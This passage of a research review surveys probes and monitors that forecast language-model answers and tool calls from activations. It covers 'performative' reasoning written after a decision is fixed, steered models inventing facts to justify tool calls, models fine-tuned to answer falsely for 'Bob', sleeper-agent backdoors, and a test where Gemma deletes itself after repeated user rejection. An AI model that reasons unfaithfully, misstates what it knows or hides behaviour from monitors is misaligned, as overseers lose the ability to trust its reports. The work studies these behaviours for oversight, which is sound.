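These are differences in slope, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was 41.7 percentage points more accurate. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very sharp for R1 and milder for GPT-OSS.

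Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident in its answer. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one answer a probability above 90 percent from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about a line of Python code, the probe first favored the answer that was correct for Python 2, then switched when R1's reasoning turned to the differences in Python 3. This suggests that the reasoning affected the answer. More generally, R1 changed course less than half as often per reasoning step when the probe was confident throughout.

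The comparison with the monitor shows when the written reasoning reveals an answer, but not how much activations add to what a good reader could predict. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" rather than guess. Without those instructions, a strong model could answer most MMLU questions correctly, and its answers would usually match R1's because R1 is usually right too.

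Forced answering is a harder baseline for the probe to beat. It needs no training data and uses all of the model's layers. When the two methods disagreed on MMLU, the forced answer was right more often early in R1's reasoning, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. But forced answering puts the model in an unusual situation, and it shows what the model would answer at that point, which may differ from what it would answer after more reasoning. Forced answering was less accurate than the probe on the smallest models in the R1 family, and on two larger ones it got worse in the second half of the reasoning.

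A linear probe did little better than guessing at this task. Averaged over all positions in R1's responses on MMLU, it was right 32 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for guessing and 88 percent for the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1 does not encode its answer in every token's activation. Halfway through a chain of thought, an activation may mostly represent the sentence around it, while the answer is readable at a few other positions, which the attention probe can learn to give more weight to. Ashok and May's linear probe probably worked because it always read the same position, right before the model had to respond.

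The attention probe might also be working out part of the answer itself, since its input includes activations from the question as well as the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it scored no better than guessing. But even a very powerful probe trained on random labels would do no better than guessing on new questions, so this check can't rule out that the probe is working out part of the answer.

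Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the early forecasts with a 7-billion-parameter model from the R1 family, using a probe that pooled only the latest 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter 29.4 percent of the time, against 26.7 percent for always guessing the most common letter. At the end, it reached 91.5 percent. They do not think this contradicts *Reasoning Theater*, because their model was smaller than the main ones in that paper and their probe used less of the text. But Boppana and colleagues also tested the 7B model, and their probe averaged 64 percent over all positions. The narrower window therefore probably matters more than the model's size, which suggests that much of the early signal comes from the question or the first lines of reasoning.

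The signal can save computation, whatever its source. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident cut 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 percent confidence saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. Boppana and colleagues summarize the savings as up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. They trained attention probes to detect that step and stopped the model there, which shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little effect on performance.

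### Tool calls before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja and colleagues make the strongest claim that models decide before they reason. They used the benchmark with the song request and a second one that mixes requests matching the available tools with requests that don't. Linear probes used the last activation before the reasoning to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. The AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the other.

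The AUROC dropped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and recovered to almost 1 by the end. The forecasts before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80 percent of cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, which later resolves. The linear probe results in *Reasoning Theater* suggest another explanation. At the 5 percent mark, the probe reads whatever word is there, and the information about the tool call may be stored at other positions. In that case, the drop would not mean the model had become less certain.

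To test whether the signal affects behavior, the researchers subtracted the average activation for requests without a tool call from the average for requests with one. They then steered the models with this direction. At the strongest setting, it changed the outcome this often:

| Model and benchmark | From calling to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
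| Qwen3-4B, second benchmark | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, second benchmark | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction for true and false statements in logic problems. No outcomes changed, so the flips didn't come simply from disturbing the activations.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new outcome. Two language models acted as judges and agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call. Steering in the other direction could make the model too cautious. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a search tool when asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. With steering, its reasoning questioned whether the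 city name needed a state, and it asked the user for more information.

These experiments show that the direction influences tool calls, but they don't show when the model decides. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the reasoning. However, they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, so steering could have changed the decision during the reasoning. A better test of early decisions would change only the last activation before the reasoning.

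The main results also lack a text-only baseline, and the prompts contain obvious clues. Some When2Call questions come with no tools, while others list one that clearly fits. In the second benchmark, the requests with and without a suitable tool come from different parts of a public leaderboard, so a probe might partly detect where a request came from. The control with the unrelated direction doesn't address this problem, because it tests what changes the model's behavior, not whether the prompt's wording would have predicted that behavior just as well.

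In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), linear probes at the first token of the response predicted whether reasoning models would finally refuse or comply, with AUROCs of 0.840 to 0.948. The baseline, a text classifier, did little better than guessing, but it was given only the first word the model wrote and not the request, where most of the clues would be. It is therefore too weak to show whether the probes predict refusals better than a classifier that reads the request.

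### When the decision appears late

Mendi and Bent did use a text baseline that read the whole input. Their probe barely beat it when applied before Qwen3-8B started to reason about whether to speak in a conversation. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's 0.631. It rose to 0.976 only at the end.

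The flat stretch may exaggerate how late the decision forms. Each linear probe read a single activation, so in the middle of the reasoning the probes could have missed information at other positions. The result at the end of the prompt is more trustworthy, because a probe there almost perfectly predicted the decisions of the version fine-tuned to answer directly. The analysis also used only 196 shortened conversations, but in full conversations Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text.

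The model's behavior also suggests that its reasoning affects its decisions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 99 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23 percent when it reasoned first. Forcing an immediate decision would therefore have been a poor way to predict what it does after reasoning. Mendi and Bent then compared decisions made after the first half of the reasoning with decisions made after neutral filler of the same length. The real reasoning moved decisions modestly toward those the model reached after its full chain of thought.

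Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that the signals appear even later on tasks that require many small steps. One task gives the model a row of digits and asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times. A model usually solves this by going through the digits in its reasoning. They trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's activation at any token. For Qwen3-32B, the network's accuracy was still 51 percent after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, then jumped to 94 percent after the last one. The whole row was in the prompt from the start, but the model had not worked out the answer in advance, or at least not in a form the network could detect.

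On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the same method found an early signal. But the answers it read from the first few tokens were correct less often than those Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal reflects a rough impression of the answer, not a completed plan.

Even a rough early reading of the answer can help decide when reasoning is unnecessary. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then switched it to a direct answer if their reading of the answer was confident enough. With a strict threshold, this skipped the rest of the reasoning for 16.2 percent of common-sense questions, 12.4 percent of MMLU questions and none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

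According to *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents typically settled on an action around the middle of their reasoning, after changing their preferred action six times on average. The median agent then wrote another 524 tokens. If this is typical, much of an agent's reasoning comes too late to affect its choice, but the choice still depends on the earlier reasoning.

### Forcing a tool call

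Forced answering also works for actions. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) used it in *SPORK* to speed up agents, which spent 16 to 37 percent of their time waiting for tools in the measured workloads. As soon as the agent writes its first token of reasoning, the system starts a second run from the same point and inserts the opening of a tool call. The model fills in the tool's name and arguments, such as a search query. If confidence in the tool's name is high, the system starts the tool while the first run continues. The system uses the result only if the agent later makes exactly the same call.

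Without a probe, the forced call from Qwen3-32B correctly named the tool that the agent later used in 74.6 to 99.6 percent of cases across five benchmarks. The highest figure is weak evidence because it comes from HotpotQA, which offers only one tool. GAIA, where the forced call was right 98.3 percent of the time, offers two. The lowest figure is the most impressive because it comes from tau2-bench, which has 30 tools across two domains.

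Predicting the full call was much harder. On GAIA, the predicted arguments matched exactly in 7.6 percent of cases at the start of the reasoning, 61.0 percent after four fifths of it, and 97.5 percent at the end. At the start, it was usually possible to predict that the model would search the web, but not the exact query. The system still reduced the 95th-percentile time to an answer on GAIA by 18 percent, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds.

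Because the inserted text forces a call, this method can predict which tool the agent will use but not whether it will use one. The agent called no tool on 11 turns of tau2-bench, and on nine of them the forced run produced a call that Bai and colleagues thought the agent should have made. Those calls were incorrect forecasts, though they might be useful as advice.

The method's accuracy also depends on how the forced call is written. When Bai and colleagues used the native call format of another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy for tool names fell to 4.5 percent. The model named the tool for the final goal instead of the one it would need next.

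Bai and colleagues also gave the same text to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and asked it to predict the larger model's calls. It matched the full call 59.0 percent of the time on tau2-bench, compared with 79.2 percent when the larger model predicted itself. On GAIA, the figures were 5.6 and 10.9 percent. The smaller model is close to a text-only baseline because it has no access to the larger one's activations. But the larger model may have predicted better only because it is better at the tasks. Testing a different model of equal ability would show whether a model has any special advantage in predicting itself.

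### Why the studies disagree

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. If a model can answer a question in one pass through its layers, the answer is available at the end of the prompt whether or not the model goes on to reason. MMLU has many such questions, while counting digits in a long row usually takes several steps. Larger models can also answer more questions in one pass. In the R1 family, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55 percent for the smallest model to 88 percent for the largest.

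Tool calls were much more predictable than decisions to speak in a conversation, and the prompts probably explain this better than difficulty does. A list of tools often makes the right action obvious, while good moments to speak are harder to recognize from the words alone. Word frequencies only weakly predicted Qwen3-8B's decisions to speak. If they predicted tool calls on When2Call with an AUROC of 0.9, most of the early signal there could be explained without assuming that the model had already decided. Testing this baseline would take little compute.

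The activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, which also limits how well any early probe can do. If the agent calls the volume control in 21 of 50 runs for "skip this song", a probe at that point can forecast the rate but not which runs will end in a call. An AUROC above 0.95 therefore suggests that most requests in the benchmark lead to the same outcome nearly every time. Even a perfect probe would score lower on a benchmark with more requests like "skip this song".

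Results also depend on which position a probe reads. The linear probes that worked best before the reasoning all read the position just before the response. In the middle of the reasoning, a linear probe can miss an answer that an attention probe finds at other positions, so a low linear-probe score there is weak evidence that the model is undecided. A high score from an attention probe may come from the question, which is also part of its input.

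These studies support the claim that on easy questions and obvious tool choices, the prompt largely fixes the outcome and reasoning seldom changes it. They don't show that models generally settle on an outcome before reasoning, because an outcome can be predictable without being decided in advance. Someone who carefully adds up a column of numbers will almost certainly reach the correct total, but they haven't chosen it beforehand. To test whether an answer was decided in advance, researchers could insert a wrong step into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as a result.

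The most useful cases for comparing interpretability tools are those where the model's final answer differs from the one it would give immediately. On easy questions, forced answering already predicts the final answer well, and any good reader of the prompt might too. If a tool could predict from the first lines of reasoning that R1 would change its answer, it would provide information that forced answering cannot.

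## Probes for what a model knows, and whether it acts on it

A model may know things that its output omits or contradicts. Some researchers call this latent knowledge and train probes to find it. For example, a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to give wrong answers that the raters don't catch. Here, "knows" means that the model's activations contain the right answer in a form that some method can extract.

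If a model represents the right answer internally but states a wrong one, a tool that detects the right answer mispredicts the model's output. The same tools can therefore rank differently on a test of knowledge than on a test of forecasting.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for latent knowledge without using labels, since people can't supply the correct answers in every setting. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

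1. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activation at the end of each version.
2. The researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.
3. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. These probabilities are p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

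Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of this loss over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Suppose the question is "Are cats mammals?" and the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, whereas two outputs of 0.5 would give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation matched the test labels better, so their evaluation needed labels for that one choice.

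Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS was therefore right and the model wrong on at least 12.9 percent of the questions, and using CCS to predict the model's answers would have failed on those. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result rests largely on UnifiedQA.

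### The most prominent feature may not be truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Let h be any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with h equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

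for every question, which is the best possible score. The proof shows that such probes could exist, but training might never find them.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a model's knowledge without using labels, can find other features instead. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive. The other two methods reliably detected the added word instead, as did CCS in many training runs. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have similar trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

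### Models that give false answers for Bob

Researchers need models that give false answers in known cases to test whether probes detect the truth or what the model is about to say. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For addition, the error was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. Given "23 + 14 = 47", a model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

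Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the right answer, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using the questions on which the two characters disagree. The outputs of middle-layer probes mostly still matched the right answer. The best method, a supervised probe that used both the "true" and "false" versions of each statement, recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers (the floor) and 0.87 for a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts (the ceiling).

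In later layers, some probes switched to following the model's output. A probe trained on a late layer may therefore predict the false answer, while one trained the same way on a middle layer tracks the truth. Comparing the layers only on Alice's prompts wouldn't reveal this difference.

CCS rarely followed the false output, but it was less accurate overall, and it got worse when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the unlabeled data instead of only Alice's easy questions. This weakens the main reason for using a method without labels. The quirky models are also a favorable case for probes, because fine-tuning had taught them the right answers on almost the same prompts. A model that misleads people for other reasons may not represent the truth in a form that probes can find as easily.

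### Elicitation without labels in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods for getting correct answers from a model without labels have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. To show its limits, the researchers built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method failed because the model did not already associate good poems with the sun.

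In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic and two research fellowships, tested CCS, other probes and prompting methods on harder data. They used Llama 3.1 models. Some methods had no labels, while others had labels for an easier task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger.

The researchers first added distracting features to proposed solutions of math problems. Adding a character's agreement with a solution to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent to the model. The problem also arose without added text. When the researchers asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were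 true, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

The next test was to detect malicious computer commands after training on data that was 99 or 100 percent safe. Only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the math, when they should have been unsure. According to the team's companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one prompting method came to classify all the liberal answers as correct. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easy task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

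Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. These methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers to check them against. Forecasts of behavior can always be checked against the model's later output, but that output can't show whether a knowledge probe was right when the model misstates what it knows.

### Facts that a model never states

Researchers can measure how much a model knows but doesn't say if they restrict themselves to questions with known answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers, it is

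K = (pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K is the fraction of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. With two acceptable wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers, there are six pairs, and a method that orders five of them correctly gives K = 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues computed K with external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and with an internal score from a linear probe on the model's activations. If the internal K is clearly higher than every external K, they count the difference as hidden knowledge.

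Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The internal K was higher than the external K in all three models, by 40 percent on average, with a gap of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. On those questions, the probe's top choice would have wrongly forecast what the model said every time.

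The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions, while the external scores had no such training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the probe learned about plausible answers.

Claims about latent knowledge are even weaker when researchers use the right answer to find it. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from chains of thought, sorted them by whether the chain had produced the right answer, and used the two groups to build a direction for each question. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for an immediate answer, rotating the prompt's last activation onto this direction raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for chain of thought. Using a single direction for a whole task left the average at 46 percent. The per-question results show that some internal state leads to the right answer,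 but not that the model could have identified that state, because the researchers needed the answer to find it.

### When knowledge and speech differ

A model can hold the right answer or not, and it can state the right answer or not, which gives four cases:

| | The model states the right answer | The model doesn't state the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows it** | An ordinary correct answer | A quirky model's answer for Bob, or a fact the model never produces |
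| **The model doesn't know it** | A lucky guess, or an answer copied from a hint | An ordinary mistake, or "I don't know" |

Suppose a model falls into the top-left case on 50 of 100 questions, the top-right on 25, the bottom-left on 5 and the bottom-right on 20. A perfect knowledge probe is right about what the model knows on all 100 questions, but if a researcher uses it to forecast whether the model will state the right answer, it is right on only 70. A perfect speech probe forecasts all 100 outcomes correctly, but it is right about what the model knows on only 70.

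When a model nearly always says what it knows, the two tests give nearly the same ranking. To tell the two kinds of probe apart, a researcher needs enough questions from the top-right and bottom-left cases, which may be rare in standard benchmarks.

The choice of test also depends on what people fear the model will do. Mallen and colleagues wanted probes that ignore the model's false output. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, studied backdoored models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They trained probes on generic question-and-answer pairs and judged them by whether they predicted when such a model would defect, meaning switch to its harmful behavior. This is a forecasting test, so a probe that always detected harmful intentions would still fail it if the model had them constantly but rarely acted on them.

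### Needing a tool and calling it

Researchers can compare the two kinds of probe directly in tool use, because they can measure both whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models attempt each question ten times without tools. If a model failed at least once, they labeled the question as needing a tool for that model. They also offered each model a calculator for arithmetic questions or a search tool for factual ones, and recorded whether the model called it.

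The models often called tools they didn't need and failed to call tools they did need. On factual questions, their behavior didn't match their need in 31 to 42 percent of cases. The last two columns, calculated from the counts for the 4,000 arithmetic questions, compare how well two methods would forecast calls: a perfect detector of need, and always predicting no call.

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Perfect need detector as a forecast | Always "no call" |
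|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 73% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 62% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 46% | 72% |

For three of the four models, a detector that perfectly identified when the model needed the calculator would predict its calls less accurately than giving the same answer every time. Accuracy favors a constant answer when calls are rare, but the results are similar with AUROC. For Llama 3.2 3B, the perfect detector would predict calls with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, because the model called the calculator a little less often when it needed it than when it didn't.

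Cheng and colleagues then trained two linear probes on the same activations from each model, one to predict need and the other to predict the call. They scored both with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the labels. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers in most of the models. On factual questions, it did so in far fewer places. The call probe scored at least 0.4 across most layers and positions in nearly every model, on both kinds of question.

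The activations therefore contained both signals. But in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds, the two probes' directions in activation space were almost at right angles. Cheng and colleagues think this explains why models don't act on what they know. However, the labels for need and calls were only weakly related, so two accurate probes were unlikely to point the same way, and the angle may only reflect the mismatch in behavior rather than explain it.

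They also classified each case by where the mismatch arose, using the need probe's output to measure what the model knew. In most mismatches, the probe correctly detected whether the model needed a tool, but the model then did the opposite. This often happened even when the probe was very confident. They call this a gap between knowing and doing.

A probe can predict a model's failures without showing that the model knows it will fail. Long multiplications are harder than short additions, and this is visible in the text, so a probe may predict failure by detecting the length of the numbers, even if the model never uses that information to assess its own ability. Cheng and colleagues note that the need signal is easier to find where the wording reveals how hard a question is, which would explain the weaker results on factual questions.

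### Using the probe to correct the model

A need probe can improve an agent because it sometimes disagrees with what the agent would do. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever their probe predicted that the model needed the tool, and blocked the call otherwise. On new arithmetic questions, this cut the rate of mismatches between needing the tool and calling it from 42 to 9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 38 to 15 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On factual questions, the rates fell from about 30 percent to 20 and 16 percent, respectively. The probe made every decision, so the remaining mismatches are its own errors. These figures don't show how many more questions the agents got right.

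Sun and colleagues, whose need probe had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, use the probe's prediction to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. Across the models they tested, this reduced tool calls by 38 percent with a 1.7 percent loss of accuracy. The best alternative that used only prompts or explicit reasoning reduced calls by 4.2 percent at comparable accuracy. On a separate benchmark of search agents, the system reduced calls by up to 56 percent without losing accuracy.

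Prompting did worse because it reduced both useful and useless tool calls. When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, each call it skipped lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking a model to reason first about whether it needed a tool could be even worse. When asked to do this, Llama 3.1 8B said it intended to call a tool but didn't produce a valid call, so its stated intention was a poor forecast of its action, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

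These results are good evidence that the probe is useful, but weaker evidence about the model's self-knowledge, since a system that judged difficulty from the text might achieve some of the same savings. If researchers had selected the probe for how well it forecast the agent's existing calls, they would have lost the disagreements with the agent that made the probe useful.

### Will the answer be right?

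Forecasting whether a model will answer correctly means predicting both whether it knows the right answer and whether it will state it. Ashok and May's probes often predicted which option a model would choose, but were near random at predicting whether that option would be wrong. The researchers suggest that a linear probe can detect only what the activations represent well, and that it does poorly on properties the model can't identify. The two-option format may also have contributed. A model that guesses still gets about half the answers right, so even a perfect reading of its uncertainty would leave many outcomes unpredictable.

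Open-ended questions remove most of these lucky guesses. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including the Llama 3.1 8B that Ashok and May used. They recorded the model's activation at the end of each trivia question, then subtracted the average activation for questions it answered wrongly from the average for questions it answered correctly. The resulting direction gives a score for any new question.

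They compared this score with text-only classifiers that used a separate model's embedding of the question. On new trivia questions, the best text classifier did slightly better than the activations. The activations did better on other kinds of factual question, beating the best baseline's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.22 for the birth years of notable people, 0.05 to 0.18 for the countries of cities, and 0.04 to 0.15 for Olympic medals, where only the largest model had a sizeable lead. Neither approach could predict success on GSM8K's math problems. The text classifiers had probably learned which trivia topics were hard, which didn't help with new topics, while the activations reflected something more general about whether the model recalled a fact. When models answered "I don't know" without being told they could, their activations also tended to have low scores, so the score did forecast what the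 model said in this case.

Reasoning makes the outcome harder to predict from the question, at least with a linear probe. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting had an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. The researchers suggest that the signal remains in a more complicated form. But the small network, like any flexible probe, may have estimated the question's difficulty on its own.

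### Correctness during the reasoning

A probe that reads the first lines of reasoning might detect whether an attempt is going well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions were logic puzzles, and the probe read the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response. Kirin used a detector to exclude responses that had already stated an answer, because the probe's input in an earlier version of the experiment had often included the conclusion.

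The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written gave 0.515, and a classifier that weighted the words in the same text gave 0.641. The probe's lead over the classifier suggests that the activations added information, but that lead depends on comparing the probe with a weak text classifier. When Kirin fine-tuned a language model to make the prediction from the same text, it reached 0.770. That comparison is also unsettled, because the fine-tuned model fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each response by its first answer instead of its last.

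The probe might also have succeeded by recognizing which puzzles were hard. On 1,164 new puzzles, the token confidence and six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681. The activations alone gave 0.683, and everything together gave 0.734. The 95 percent interval for the increase from adding activations ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so they may have added nothing. Kirin notes that this comparison can't show how much of the probe's signal reflected difficulty.

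Kirin then controlled for difficulty by pairing a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right response higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. The classifier that weighted words reached 75 percent, so the signal was also in the text. In most pairs, the wrong response reached its answer sooner. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong response reached its answer sooner and 52 percent of the time otherwise, so it may mostly have detected how early the answer came. On GSM8K, the same test gave 53 percent, with an interval that included chance.

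The probe's scores still had some practical value. Kirin used a similar probe on finished answers to decide which ones to withhold, and accuracy on the 70 percent it kept rose by 4.2 percentage points. But when several responses to the same question were available, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond checking how far they agreed.

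## Comparing tools on what a model will do next

Scores from separate studies can't show which tool forecasts best, because each study has its own model, task and baselines. Ivanova and colleagues ran eight methods on the same nine tasks, which they designed to be hard for anyone who only reads the chain of thought.

### Nine tasks and eight methods

Three tasks involve predicting what a model will do next: whether it will stop reasoning soon, whether it will delete itself, and how it will answer a follow-up question. Two involve judging whether an opinion in the prompt, from the user or from a professor, swayed the model. Two more involve judging whether a chain of thought has a rare answer or an unusual length compared with others the model wrote for the same prompt. The remaining tasks are to estimate how certain the model is partway through its reasoning, and to choose which sentences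 to keep when shortening that reasoning. The self-deletion task uses Gemma 3 27B, and nearly all the others use Qwen3-32B.

Four of the methods are trained on labeled examples of each task: a linear probe, an attention probe, a probe on SAE features, and a TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts from the text. The other four are monitors in which GPT-5.2 reads the chain of thought. Two of them answer yes or no, and two give a score from 0 to 100. One monitor of each type also sees a handful of labeled examples. The sentence-selection task needed different methods.

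Ivanova and colleagues tested every method on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They usually used two test sets, such as moral dilemmas like those in the training data and questions about sarcasm. For stopping and self-deletion, they kept the same test puzzles and changed the training data. Methods trained on other math and logic puzzles in the familiar condition, and on chemistry questions, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and general reasoning in the unfamiliar one. The main score is g-mean², which is 0.25 at chance.

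### Will the model stop reasoning?

Qwen3-32B often keeps checking an answer it already has. In one run, it solved a counting problem about ice cream, then checked its work 13 times without changing the answer. The researchers cut such chains of thought just before Qwen stated an answer, and the task was to predict whether it would stop within the next 100 tokens. A case counted as "no" only if at least 45 of 50 continuations ran for more than 200 tokens. Cutting just before an answer made even the "no" cases look as if they were about to end.

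All three probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar inputs. With only 58 test cases, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the probes are clearly better than chance but can't be ranked against each other. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance. With a cutoff tuned on chemistry questions, even the monitors that gave scores predicted a stop in 93 percent of cases, though only half were stops. On familiar inputs, their AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.62.

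TF-IDF, which uses only the text, also beat the monitors by a wide margin, so the text contained a signal that GPT-5.2 missed. The monitors' poor results therefore don't show that the activations hold a signal the text lacks. Ivanova and colleagues tried one model with a few prompts, and they don't claim that every monitor would fail.

### Will Gemma delete itself?

The test set has 100 conversations in which Gemma has a command for deleting itself and the user rejects every answer it gives. Each conversation is cut off after a message from the user. In a conversation of this kind about how many holes a sliced bagel has, Gemma called itself "broken" in its 14th reply and issued the command in its 16th.

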